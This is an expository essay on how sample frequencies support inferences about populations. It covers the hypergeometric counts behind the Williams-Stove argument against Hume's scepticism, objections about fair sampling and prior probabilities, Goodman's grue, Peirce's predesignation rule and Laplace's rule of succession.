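# From a Sample to a Population: When Observed Frequencies Support Statistical Inference

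## What a count says, and what can be calculated about samples

Statistical inference, in its simplest form, is reasoning from a frequency counted in some individuals to a claim about others that nobody has counted. Opinion polls and drug trials depend on it, as do everyday generalizations such as the belief that ravens are black. Philosophers treat it as part of the problem of induction, David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what makes it reasonable to extend past experience to unobserved cases. For statisticians, it is a practical problem of how to choose samples and how far to trust them. Both groups use the same piece of mathematics, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713, but they disagree about how much that mathematics settles.

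The *population* is the set of all $N$ individuals that a claim is about. The *sample* is the set of $n$ individuals from the population that someone has observed. An *attribute* is the property whose frequency is in question, such as being black or having voted. The *relative frequency* of an attribute in a set is the fraction of individuals in the set that have it.

Suppose an ornithologist looks at 100 ravens and finds that 95 are black. She can report that count, but she may also want to say that about 95% of all ravens are black, and that the next raven she meets has a 95% probability of being black.

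The claim about her 100 birds could be wrong if she miscounted or took a crow for a raven, but if she counted correctly, no fact about any other raven can make it false. The claim about all ravens could be false even if her count is perfect, since she may have spent the week in the one district where the black ones live. The claim about the next raven also goes beyond her count, but it gives a probability for a single bird. That bird will be either black or not black, and inspecting it won't reveal a figure of 95%. If it is white, 95% may still have been the right probability to give beforehand.

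Many of the philosophical names for these steps come from Rudolf Carnap, who tried in the mid-twentieth century to build a formal logic of induction. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his classification. *Inverse inference* goes from the frequency in a sample to the frequency in the population, as when a pollster forecasts an election. *Direct inference* goes from a known frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members or subsets. In the encyclopedia's example, if 15% of American cigarette smokers have lung disease, one may expect a figure close to 15% among smokers in California. *Predictive inference*, which Carnap thought the most fundamental kind, goes directly from one sample to another that does not overlap it.

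The ornithologist can reach a conclusion about the next raven in two ways. She can infer the frequency in the population from her sample and then apply that frequency to the next bird, which is an inverse inference followed by a direct one. Or she can infer directly from the 100 birds to the 101st, without any claim about ravens in general. The view that this general claim is an unnecessary middle step goes back, according to the encyclopedia, to John Stuart Mill and Carnap.

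Older books differ in how they use these names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Induction* record two rival conventions. Donald Cary Williams, the Harvard philosopher whose *The Ground of Induction* (1947) is the source of much of the modern debate, called an inference inverse if it derives the probability of A given B from the probability of B given A, as Bayes' theorem does. David Stove, who defended Williams in 1986, reported an older usage in which "inverse" meant going from a frequency to a probability and "direct" meant the reverse. The step from "most of these balls are red" to "this ball is probably red" is inverse in that older usage but direct in the usage that Carnap's classification made standard.

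### If probability just is a frequency

Finite frequentism defines the probability of an attribute in a finite class as its relative frequency among the actual members of that class. The view is appealing because it lets us find a probability by counting, but philosophers have mostly given it up as an account of what probabilities are. Steeger, discussing Alan Hájek's fifteen arguments against it, describes a rough consensus that frequentists cannot save the analysis by saying it was only an idealisation.

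Those arguments concern what the word "probability" means. The ornithologist has a more immediate difficulty, because a finite frequentist has to tell her which class to use. If the class is the 100 ravens in her notebook, the probability of black is 0.95 by definition, but the next raven is not in that class, so the definition gives her no reason to expect anything of it. If the class is all ravens, it includes the next one, but nobody has counted it, so she would have to infer its frequency from her sample before she could state a probability. Even if finite frequentism is correct about the meaning of the word, she still needs an argument for drawing conclusions about unobserved ravens from the ones she has observed.

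### Counting the possible samples

Any such argument has to start from what is true of samples in general, and much of this can be established by counting. A group of five ravens, three black and two white, contains ten possible pairs. Both birds are black in three of these pairs, one is black and one white in six, and both are white in one.

The same count works for any numbers. Let a population of $N$ individuals contain $K$ with the attribute, and write $\binom{a}{b}$ for the number of ways of choosing $b$ things from $a$. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples of size $n$. To build one with exactly $k$ individuals that have the attribute, choose those $k$ from the $K$ and then the remaining $n-k$ from the $N-K$ that lack it. The share of all possible samples that contain exactly $k$ is therefore

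$$\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Mathematicians call this the hypergeometric distribution. For mixed pairs of ravens, it gives the correct proportion, $3 \times 2 / 10$, or six in ten.

The quantity of interest is usually the share of *matching samples*, those whose relative frequency lies within a stated margin of the population's. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* uses the example of 95 white balls and 5 black ones, with a margin of five percentage points. A sample of 10 matches if it contains no more than one black ball, and a sample of 30 can contain up to three. Every sample of 50 matches, because there are only five black balls and five in fifty is still within the margin. The paper leaves it to intuition that the share of matching samples rises with sample size, but the formula gives 92.3% for samples of 10, 97.3% for samples of 30, and 100%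 for samples of 50.

For large populations the sum over all those terms becomes tedious, and two summary numbers do nearly as well. One is the average. Over all possible samples of a given size, the average relative frequency is exactly the population's own, $p = K/N$. The other is the standard deviation, which measures how far the samples typically stray from that average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

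The part containing $p$ shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and halving it takes a sample four times as large. The part containing $N$ is the finite-population factor. It is zero when the sample is the whole population, because the sample frequency must then equal $p$, and nearly one when the sample is a small fraction of the population. When $n$ is large and $p$ is not too near 0 or 1, the sample frequencies form a bell curve around $p$, with about 68% of samples within one standard deviation and about 95% within two.

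Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, use a barrel of 100,000 balls, one third each blue, yellow and black, from which someone takes 1,000. They point out that the vast majority of the possible sets of 1,000 have roughly the same proportions of colours as the barrel. They give no figure, but we can calculate one for the blue balls. Since $p(1-p)$ is two ninths, dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points before the finite-population correction. The correction factor is the square root of 99,000/99,999, or 0.995, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.48 points. About 96% of all possible samples fall within three points of the barrel's proportion, or a little over two standard deviations, and so contain between 304 and 363 blue balls.

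The other 4% are a small share of the possible samples, but there are still very many of them. The number of different sets of 1,000 balls that one could take from this barrel has 2,431 digits, and the number of misleading sets has 2,429.

People often expect that a bigger population needs a proportionately bigger sample. It hardly does, as one can see by keeping the sample at 1,000 and the blue balls at one third while the barrel grows:

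| Balls in the barrel | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Samples within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.05 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 96.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.48 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.49 | 95.6% |
| no limit | 1.49 | 95.6% |

The finite-population factor makes a real difference when the sample is half the barrel. When the sample is one ball in a hundred, the factor has almost no effect, and going on to an infinite barrel lowers the share of matching samples by about a tenth of a percentage point. The bottom row gives the limit that the shares approach as the barrel grows. An infinite population has infinitely many samples of 1,000, so there is no share of them to count, and Campbell and Franklin have good reason to restrict their claim to finite populations. The bottom row also gives the figure for drawing with each ball put back before the next is taken, in which case the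 simpler binomial formula replaces the hypergeometric one.

A more serious worry is that the standard deviation depends on $p$, which the sampler does not know. But $p(1-p)$ never exceeds one quarter, its value when exactly half the population has the attribute. Even then, a little under 95% of samples of 1,000 lie within three percentage points of $p$. A sampler can therefore choose a sample size and a margin in advance, without knowing the population's size or makeup, and be sure that most samples of that size will match the population to within that margin.

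The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Cary Williams* (2013) illustrates a modern version of Bernoulli's result with penguins. If 35% of all penguins are at least seven years old, then in well over nine tenths of the possible samples of 2,500 penguins, between 33% and 37% are at least that old. (The formula gives about 96%.) The entry also cites Stove's example of samples of 3,020 individuals, the vast majority of which match the population to within three percentage points, whatever the population. He is right, since about 99.9% of them match that closely even when the population is evenly divided.

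These percentages lean on the bell curve, which is an approximation. Anyone who distrusts it can fall back on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. For a margin $\varepsilon$, it limits the share of samples outside the margin to at most

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Lemmata*, a supplement on the proofs, prints this bound without squaring the margin. That must be a slip, because for the barrel it would put fewer than 1% of samples outside the three-point margin, when the true figure is over 4%. The correct bound guarantees only that about three quarters of the barrel's samples match, though 96% do. This gap helps explain some of the very large samples in the philosophical literature. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* uses samples of 250,000 and a margin of one point, for which Chebyshev's inequality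 guarantees that at least 99% match even in the worst case. By the bell curve, samples of about 16,600 would be enough for 99% to match.

All of these results describe the collection of possible samples, so they hold however a sample is drawn from the barrel. They hold if somebody stirs it and draws blindfolded, if somebody skims balls off the top, or if a person who likes blue picks out 1,000 blue balls one at a time. Her sample is in the other 4% and about as unrepresentative as a sample can be, yet 96% of the sets she could have taken still lie within three points of one third. A share of possible samples is therefore not yet a probability that a particular sample matches. Getting from one to the other requires a further premise, and random selection is one way to supply it.

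### From a class to one of its members

In the simplest step from a proportion to a probability, someone is about to draw one ball from a barrel of 100, 99 of them red. Nearly everyone would agree that the ball will probably be red, and Campbell and Franklin put the support for that conclusion at 99%. Williams, following Charles Sanders Peirce, called this pattern of reasoning the statistical or proportional syllogism. It has the form "the proportion of *F*s that are *G* is *r*; *a* is an *F*; so the probability that *a* is *G* is *r*." It extends the textbook syllogism (all *F*s are *G*, *a* is an *F*, so *a* is *G*) to proportions below 100%, where the conclusion is probable rather than certain. Some logicians hold that the probability is exactly *r*, but Williams needed only the weaker claim that it is high when *r* is high.

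A particular ball is either red or not, so using the frequency of red in a class as the probability that one of its members is red needs justification. The supplement on the proofs derives this probability from a symmetry assumption. Suppose that exactly one of three numbered balls is red. There are three possible arrangements, one for each ball that could be red. If one's probabilities are symmetrical, meaning that they stay the same when the balls swap numbers, then each arrangement has a probability of one third. Ball 1 is red in just one of them, so the probability that it is red is one third, the same as the frequency of red. The argument extends to any number of balls and any frequency.

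Carnap thought that logic itself requires symmetry. He wrote that individuals differ but deserve "equal rights before the tribunal of logic". The supplement calls symmetry a substantive assumption, which seems the better description. Unlike counting subsets, the statistical syllogism requires a view about what anyone should expect of ball 1 compared with ball 2, namely that nothing the reasoner knows favours either.

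This condition on the syllogism is easy to violate. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes an urn with two compartments, one holding 999 white balls and the other a single black ball. A woman knows this, and knows that she is about to draw from the compartment with the black ball. She would be foolish to expect a white ball, even though 99.9% of the balls in the urn are white and the ball she is about to draw is in the urn.

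A statistical syllogism can lose all its force when someone adds a true premise, which cannot happen to an ordinary syllogism. If all the balls are white and this is one of them, then it is white, and further information about compartments cannot change that unless it contradicts a premise. Carnap's remedy was the requirement of total evidence, under which a person should apply a statistical syllogism only after taking account of everything relevant that she knows.

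Defenders of the syllogism do not regard this as a weakness. Campbell and Franklin hold that probability is always relative to premises. The conclusion is improbable given both the frequency and the news about the compartments, but it is still highly probable given the frequency alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams makes the same point with air travel. A passenger who knows only that the vast majority of flights land safely can be confident that hers will. If she has also just seen the wheels fall off, she is reasoning from different premises, which support a different conclusion.

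This is right as far as it goes, but it makes the syllogism a relation between propositions, and people want to know what to believe. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* raises this difficulty. The conclusion could be called reasonable for somebody who believed only the premises and her reasons for them, but everyone knows many other things. A useful condition has to be that none of these is relevant, and there is no simple test for relevance.

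Even the description of a case can add relevant information. In the encyclopedia's example, 10% of the candidates for the board of a company called Albert Smith Corp will get a seat, and Albert Smith Jr is a candidate. Nobody would put his chances at 10%, although his name is the only information added to the statistic. He also belongs to other classes, such as sons of founders, in which the frequency of success may be quite different, and the syllogism has no rule for choosing among these classes.

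The statistical syllogism applies to a whole sample as it does to a single ball, because a sample is one member of the class of possible samples. In Campbell and Franklin's barrel, about 96% of the possible samples of 1,000 balls are within three percentage points of one third blue. If somebody takes out 1,000 balls and nothing else relevant is known, the probability that between 304 and 363 of them are blue is therefore about 0.96. This is direct inference, with the composition of the barrel as a premise. Williams's innovation was to use the fact that most samples match the barrel this closely when its composition is unknown. But suppose the 1,000 balls came off the top, and before anyone has looked at them, a reliable person who has just inspected the barrel mentions that the top layer was mostly blue. Anyone who has heard this should now expect mostly blue balls, even though 96% of the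 possible samples still match the barrel.

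## Arguing from most samples to this sample

Williams thought the statistical syllogism and the arithmetic of samples were together enough to justify induction. Stove revised and defended Williams's argument in *The Rationality of Induction*. Williams pictured an enormous barrel containing every possible sample of a given size from the population, and called its contents the hyper-population. Most of these samples match the population, whatever the population is like.

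Suppose an ornithologist has seen 1,000 ravens and 950 of them were black. The argument goes like this:

1. Whatever colours ravens are, at least 94% of the possible samples of 1,000 ravens match the whole population to within three percentage points.
2. These 1,000 ravens are one of those samples.
3. So there is a probability of at least 0.94 that these ravens match the population to within three points.
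4. Of these ravens, 95% are black.
5. So there is a probability of at least 0.94 that between 92% and 98% of all ravens are black.

Step 3 is the statistical syllogism applied to samples instead of balls. Step 5 follows because matching is symmetric. If the sample is within three points of the population, the population is within three points of the sample.

Hume argued that nothing justifies our expecting unobserved things to resemble observed ones. An a priori argument cannot justify it, because we can conceive of nature changing its course, and an argument from experience would already assume the resemblance. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* points out that Hume considered only a priori arguments for certain conclusions and empirical arguments for probable ones. Stove thought he had an a priori argument for a probable conclusion. Its general premises are a theorem about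 counting and a principle of logic, and neither assumes that nature is uniform.

Williams also did without prior probabilities. According to Campbell and Franklin, Bernoulli and Laplace thought that inferring from sample to population required inverting the reasoning from population to sample. The standard method is Bayes' theorem, which requires a probability for each possible makeup of the population before the sample is seen. The five steps include no such probabilities. Two early reviewers, William Kneale and Max Black, suspected Williams of inverting the reasoning without admitting it. Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, rejects the argument but clears Williams of this charge. He regards the last step as mere arithmetic and thinks the substantive inference is in step 3.

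### Does the sample have to be fair?

Most critics have attacked step 3, which treats the ornithologist's ravens as if they had been drawn at random from the hyper-population, though they were not. Alice Ambrose, reviewing Williams in 1948, wrote that the step needs some assurance that every sample is as likely to be drawn as any other. Frederick Will argued in the same year that even if matching samples are more numerous, that alone is no reason to expect them to turn up more often. When Stove revived the argument, two of his reviewers raised the objection again. Brown added that any evidence of fair sampling would itself be inductive, which brings back Hume's problem. Marcus Giaquinto asked readers to suppose that a high proportion of ravens are not black, but that these birds live in remote places and are hard to spot. Observers would then probably get an unrepresentative sample, even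 though most large samples are representative.

Campbell and Franklin quote all four and reply that the critics demand too much. In their view, the ornithologist doesn't need to know that her sample is unbiased, as long as she has no reason to think it is biased. Williams had called the demand for such knowledge "extortionate and self-contradictory", arguing that she could know her sample was unbiased only if she already knew the makeup of the population. That argument works only if "unbiased" means that the sample matches the population. Ambrose was asking about the method of drawing the sample, and people can know that a lottery treats all tickets alike without knowing which one will win.

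Campbell and Franklin have a better answer to Ambrose. Suppose a barrel holds 100 numbered balls, 99 of them red, and someone always takes ball 85. This method isn't random, and repeating it would never produce a different ball. But as long as he has no reason to think ball 85 is the one that isn't red, he can still be 99% confident that it is red.

The paper on Stove's argument reaches the same verdict with a tube of 100 balls in single file, 99 white and one black. A woman knows that she will get the ball at end A. If somebody chose the black ball's position by lottery when loading the tube, she can be 99% confident of getting a white ball, even though her own choice is fixed. The paper proves more generally that the syllogism is safe for anyone with excellent reasons to believe that she is as likely to get any particular item with the attribute as any particular item without it.

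This also weakens Millican's objection that our samples come entirely from the past, while the conclusions we draw from them are typically about the future. He argues that if we divide a population and sample only one part, the counting argument fails for the other part. But the argument works for the tube, even though the woman can reach only one end, because she knows about the lottery. The ornithologist has no comparable account of what determined which ravens would be white, or in which century.

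Finally, Campbell and Franklin argue that their critics rely on the same inference. Somebody with a random sample has to reason that most large random samples match the population, that this is a large random sample, and that it therefore probably matches. They say that if this reasoning is acceptable, it must also be acceptable without the word "random", because the premises are still true and the argument has the same form. They challenge the critics to name an additional premise that would make the difference, and doubt that there is one.

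A lottery gives every possible sample the same chance of being drawn, so if 96% of the possible samples match the population, there is a 96% chance of drawing one that does. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, distinguishes two principles that people confuse. David Lewis's Principal Principle sets a person's degree of belief in an event equal to the chance of that event. Hans Reichenbach's principle sets it equal to the frequency in a class to which the individual belongs. The critic can appeal to the chance of the draw when there is a lottery, but without one Campbell and Franklin have only a frequency in a class, and a sample belongs to many classes.

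Giaquinto's ravens show how much this matters. Suppose there are 10,000 ravens, with 6,000 black ones in the valleys and 4,000 white ones in the mountains. An ornithologist watches 100 birds in the valleys. In about 97% of all possible samples of 100, the percentage of black ravens is within ten points of the population's. But no valley sample comes that close, because every valley sample is 100% black and the population is 60% black. Her sample belongs both to the class of all possible samples and to the class of valley samples. Valley samples are fewer than one in $10^{22}$ of the total, too few to noticeably affect the 97%, but they are the only samples she could have collected.

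Campbell and Franklin answer that watching the valleys doesn't stop her from seeing any white ravens that are there. She has been unlucky, which is always a possibility in induction. Reichenbach's principle also supports them, since it recommends the narrowest class *for which reliable statistics exist*. The ornithologist can calculate the share of matching samples among all samples of 100, but she doesn't know the share among valley samples. If she really knew nothing about birds or places, it would be hard to say what she should use other than the share among all samples.

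Real ornithologists know a lot about both. Campbell and Franklin suspect Giaquinto of relying on this knowledge, and they mention that swans are white in some places and black in others. They allow that someone generalizing about animals from one locality should perhaps lower her confidence "to some minor degree". But the counting argument doesn't determine how far she should lower it. If she thinks there is one chance in ten that the mountain ravens are different enough to prevent a match, then the probability of a match is at most 90%. That limit is the same whether she observes 100 valley ravens or 250,000. To set it, she has to judge how probable it is that the mountain ravens are different, which is the kind of prior judgement Williams hoped to avoid.

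The paper on Stove's argument makes the same calculation for a philosopher who lands on the planet Yog and collects 250,000 birds. She knows nothing about the birds there, and a demon may have made her sample unrepresentative. If she assigns probability $k$ to that possibility, the probability that her sample matches the population cannot exceed $1-k$. If $k$ is above 0.01, this is less than the 99% claimed in Stove's argument.

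She could try to rule this out with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives her the 99% when she applies it to samples, but it also gives the demon a probability of one half when she applies it to whether there is a demon. Campbell and Franklin would call the demon a bare possibility, and they hold that bare possibilities are so numerous that they cancel out. Most people would agree with them about demons, but the claim that possibilities cancel out is a claim about their probabilities, and counting samples cannot establish it.

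It is also unclear when someone has "no reason" to suspect bias. Bipin Indurkhya, another critic whom Campbell and Franklin discuss, imagined a sealed room containing a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes a ball out through a slot, takes it back, and repeats this 3,000 times. The ball is black 95% of the time. Indurkhya thought no rational person would conclude that about 95% of the balls in the room are black, since the person inside might be using just two balls. Campbell and Franklin agree caution is reasonable, because the set-up looks like a trick. Indurkhya then replaced the person with a machine that nobody understands, and they answer that this is still suspicious. They may be right, but if ignorance of how a machine selects balls is a reason for suspicion, ignorance of how nature selects our ravens should be too.

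### What the count does to the probability

Suppose a sampler draws her sample by lottery and nobody disputes that it is fair. A problem still arises in getting to step 5 when she looks at what she has drawn.

A factory fills barrels with a million balls each. In 99% of the barrels, half the balls are red, and in the other 1%, 70% are red. A woman who knows this draws 100 balls at random from one barrel. Her sample matches the barrel if their percentages of red balls are within ten points of each other. If the barrel is 50% red, the sample matches when it has between 40 and 60 red balls, which happens 96% of the time. If the barrel is 70% red, it matches when it has between 60 and 80, which happens 98% of the time. So before she counts the red balls, the probability of a match is at least 96% whichever kind of barrel she has.

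She counts 61 red balls. This is eleven points from 50% and nine points from 70%, so her sample matches only if she has one of the rare barrels. A half-red barrel produces exactly 61 red balls in about 0.71% of samples, and a 70% red barrel does so in about 1.30%. Among 100,000 barrels from this factory, about 704 of the 99,000 half-red barrels and 13 of the 1,000 rare ones would produce this count. The probability that her sample matches is therefore 13 in 717, or about 2%.

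If she had drawn 60 red balls, a match would have been certain, because 60 is within ten points of both 50 and 70. The 96% is an average over all the counts she might have got. It was the right probability before she knew the count, but it does not apply to each count separately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on induction traces this objection to Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher. Hacking distinguished two meanings of "highly probable". Bernoulli's theorem shows that the statement "this sample matches its population" is "usually right", meaning that a person who made it about many samples would seldom be wrong. Williams needed the statement to be "credible on each occasion of use", which does not follow from its being usually right. The entry places the mistake in the last step of the argument, where Millican sees no problem. Millican is right that matching is symmetric, but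 getting from "the sample matches" to a figure for the population also requires knowing how many red balls the sample contains, and adding this information can change the probability that the sample matches.

A defender can reply that the theory predicts this. Campbell and Franklin hold that nobody should generalize from a sample she has reason to think unrepresentative. The woman knows that nearly all of the factory's barrels are half red, so she has an excellent reason to distrust a sample with 61 red balls. Her knowledge of the factory defeats the inference, just as information about the top layer of a barrel would. The defender says that for someone who knew nothing about the factory, and so had no such reason, the probability of a match would still be 96%.

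Whether ignorance can restore the inference depends on what the ignorant person believes instead. She still knows that her sample contains 61 red balls, so it belongs to the class of samples from this barrel with exactly 61 red. Either every sample in that class matches the barrel or none does, depending on the barrel, so the share of matching samples is 100% or zero and never 96%. If she wants a probability between those two, she has to weigh the possible barrels against one another. There are several ways of weighing them that someone might call ignorance, and they lead to very different answers:

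| What she assumes before drawing | Probability of a match before counting | Probability of a match after 61 red |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's figures (99% of barrels half red, 1% of them 70% red) | 96% | 2% |
| The barrel is 50% or 70% red, each equally likely | 97% | 65% |
| Every percentage of red from 0 to 100 is equally likely | 98% | 96% |
| Every possible colouring of the million balls is equally likely | 96% | practically zero |

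The third row gives the result a defender would hope for, and it explains why the argument seems so natural. But that result depends on a prior probability, which the argument was not supposed to need. The last row is more awkward for Williams and Stove. If every colouring is equally likely, then each ball is as likely to be red as not, whatever colours the others are. A barrel of a million balls is then almost certain to be very close to half red, and a sample of 100 barely changes that expectation.

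Somebody who assigns probabilities in this way is a good model of Hume's sceptic. She accepts that most samples match and, since hers was chosen by lottery, that it will probably match too. After counting 61 red balls, she decides that hers is one of the exceptions and expects half of the remaining balls to be red. She has made no mistake in arithmetic or probability. Carnap, as Williamson explains, saw that this assignment rules out learning from experience and chose others that permit it. His choice was sensible for someone building a logic of induction, but it can't be used against a sceptic who doubts that experience is a guide.

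Defenders could keep the 96% by denying that a person's beliefs have to follow from prior probabilities. They would then have to give up the standard assumption that degrees of belief given some evidence are conditional probabilities, which Williamson shows conflicts with even a simple form of Reichenbach's principle. He defends a non-standard Bayesian theory to accommodate direct inference. They would still need a reason to ignore the 61 red balls when deciding how probable a match is, and then to rely on them when stating what the barrel contains.

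### Green, grue and Peirce's eminent men

Williams's theorem about samples holds for every attribute, which makes the argument look powerful but also creates a problem. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody does. Let $t$ be next New Year's Day, and suppose that there are 100,000 emeralds, of which people will have seen 1,000 before then. All 1,000 are green, so they are all also grue.

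The argument for ravens can now be applied to both green and grue emeralds. At least 94% of the possible samples of 1,000 emeralds match the population in their proportion of green stones, so the probability that 97% or more of all emeralds are green is at least 0.94. At least 94% of the same samples match the population in their proportion of grue stones, so the probability that 97% or more are grue is also at least 0.94. But an emerald can be both green and grue only if somebody sees it before New Year's Day, which limits the overlap to 1% of emeralds. The two conclusions are therefore incompatible, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, yet they add up to at least 1.88.

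The emeralds people have examined weren't chosen at random from all the emeralds there are, but a random draw would help only with a further assumption. Most of us believe that an emerald has its colour before anyone looks at it. If so, drawing different emeralds would have changed which ones are grue but not which ones are green, so a random draw gives a fair sample of green and an unfair one of grue. Somebody who thinks that all emeralds are grue would say the opposite, because she believes that each stone is grue whether or not it is drawn, and that its colour depends on whether anybody sees it before New Year's Day. We have very good grounds for thinking that looking at emeralds doesn't affect their colour, but those grounds come from experience and not from counting samples.

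Peirce had already put a restriction on attributes in *Reasoning from Samples*, where he gave two rules for induction. The sample must be random, and the investigator must decide which attribute to look for before examining the sample. He called the second rule predesignation. It is needed because every sample is peculiar in countless ways, so someone who looks at the sample first can always find some peculiarity.

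He demonstrated this by taking the first name on pages 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 of a biographical index. That gave him five eminent people, four of whom had known dates of birth and death. Three of the four were born in a year ending in zero, three died in autumn, and all four died on a day of the month divisible by three. Peirce also noticed that if you double the year of death and add one, the last digit of the result is the same as the tens digit of the year. Francis Baring died in 1810, which gives 3,621, whose last digit matches the tens digit of 1810. The pattern holds for only one year in ten, but it fits all four men. If someone had named the pattern first, four people would all fit it about once in 10,000 tries, but Peirce found it by searching.

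The same thing happens with large samples. If a sample has a 96% probability of matching its population on any one attribute, someone who checks 100 unrelated attributes should expect about four of them not to match. The probability that all 100 match is less than 2%. An investigator who picks an attribute because its frequency in her sample is surprising is likely to pick one of the four. Step 3 of Williams's argument is then unreliable, even though the investigator drew the sample by lottery, because she used that sample to choose the attribute.

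Peirce's rule does not solve the problem of grue, however. Goodman could have named his attribute before anyone had seen an emerald, and it would still have fit every emerald observed up to New Year's Eve. Predesignation prevents people from searching a sample for patterns, but it does not help them choose between two attributes that were both named in advance and both fit the sample.

### Where the argument still works

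Peirce claimed less than Williams did. He thought it absurd to say that the premises of an induction make its conclusion probable. In his view, induction is justified because the method is right on average in the long run, and nearly right more often than it is far from right. This is the first of Hacking's two senses, and the factory's barrels do not count against it. A person who says "this sample matches" about every sample she draws there will be right about 96% of the time, even counting the occasions when she draws 61 red balls and is almost certainly wrong. Statisticians later built confidence intervals on the same idea.

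Peirce's definition of a random sample needs tightening for this to be true. He required a method that would, in the long run, take each individual as often as any other. A machine that tosses a coin and releases either all the red balls or all the others from a half-red barrel meets this requirement, since each ball comes out half the time. Its samples average 50% red, but each one is either all red or without any red. Ambrose's condition rules this machine out because it requires each possible *sample* to be as likely as any other.

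With a lottery of that kind and an attribute named in advance, the first three steps of the Williams-Stove argument are sound for someone who has not yet looked at the sample. Once she has looked, she can keep roughly the same figure if, before looking, she thought the percentages near the observed one were about equally likely. She should give it up if she has strong evidence for a different percentage, as the buyer from the factory does.

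Most scientific samples aren't drawn by lottery, and many don't need to be. Campbell and Franklin remark that nobody measuring the specific gravity of a new substance would bother to repeat the test in different parts of the world, whereas anyone surveying musical taste should ask different types of people. The cases differ because of what we already know about substances and about taste. The philosopher John Norton bases a general account of induction on this point, arguing that particular facts about a subject justify particular inferences within it. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* gives his example of bismuth. A chemist can take the melting point of a few samples as that of bismuth in general, because bismuth is an element and elements are mostly uniform in such respects. Her reason would no longer be enough if, for instance, she learned that her samples were impure.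 Chemists also had to learn from samples that elements are uniform, so Brown's complaint about circularity applies to this reason too, and a sceptic of Hume's kind would not accept it.

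## Reversing the inference with prior probabilities

Williams tried to infer from a sample to its population without prior probabilities, but the woman who drew 61 red balls needed them. Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating such probabilities in light of the sample.

Suppose that an unknown number $K$ of the $N$ ravens in the world are black. An ornithologist gives every possible value of $K$, from 0 to $N$, a prior probability $P(K)$. She then draws $n$ ravens by lottery and finds that $k$ are black. For each value of $K$, the hypergeometric formula gives the probability of that result. She multiplies it by the prior and divides by the total over all possible values, so that her new probabilities add up to 1:

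$$P(K \mid k) = \frac{P(K)\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\sum_{J=0}^{N} P(J)\binom{J}{k}\binom{N-J}{n-k}}$$

If there were only four ravens, she could do this in her head. Say she thinks that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 black ravens are equally likely, and she draws two birds, both black. Four birds make six possible pairs. Both birds are black in one of those pairs if two of the four ravens are black, in three if three are, and in all six if all four are. Her probabilities for two, three and four black ravens are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : 6, or 10%, 30% and 60%. The next raven is certain to be black if all four are and has an even chance if three are, so its probability is 60% plus half of 30%, or 75%.

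### Laplace's rule of succession

That 75% is a case of a general rule. If every value of $K$ is equally likely beforehand, and $k$ of the $n$ ravens drawn are black, then the probability that the next one is black is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

For 95 black ravens in 100, this is 96/102, or about 94%. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the rule in the eighteenth century for trials that could continue indefinitely. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the version for finite populations to two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, who published it in 1799. Several others rediscovered it, including the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918. The formula for finite populations is the same as Laplace's, so it does not depend on the population size $N$.

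To see why $N$ drops out, suppose that every number of black birds is equally likely in a flock of $N$ ravens, and that one bird, chosen at random, flies away. The remaining flock has exactly $j$ black birds if the original had $j$ and a non-black bird flew away, or if it had $j+1$ and a black bird flew away. The chances of those departures are $(N-j)/N$ and $(j+1)/N$, which add up to $(N+1)/N$ whatever $j$ is, so every number of black birds is still equally likely in the smaller flock. The ornithologist can keep removing birds this way until only 101 remain, the 100 she has drawn and the next one.

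Those 101 birds include either 95 or 96 black ones, since she has seen 95. If there are 95, the unseen bird is one of the six that aren't black, and the chance of leaving out one of those is 6/101. If there are 96, the unseen bird is black, and the chance of leaving out a black one is 96/101. The odds are therefore 96 to 6 that it is black.

If ravens are numerous, Bayes' theorem also gives her a probability of about 96% that between 89% and 98% of all ravens are black. This is the sort of conclusion Williams wanted, and it holds after she has looked at her sample. But it depends on the uniform prior, which has some odd consequences.

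Suppose she draws 1,000 ravens out of 100,000 and every one is black. The next is then black with a probability of 1,001/1,002. The probability that *all* 100,000 are black, however, is

$$\frac{n+1}{N+1} = \frac{1{,}001}{100{,}001}$$

which is about 1%. She isn't in much doubt about ravens in general, since the probability that at least 99% of them are black is over 99.99%. But 99,000 birds remain, and a single white one would refute the generalization. The uniform prior gave "all ravens are black" a probability of one in 100,001, and although her sample made it a thousand times more probable, it is still improbable.

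Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, noticed this in the nineteenth century. After 100 favourable instances, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being favourable. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", but he thought it was right for somebody who knew nothing except the instances. We also know that many things in nature follow laws.

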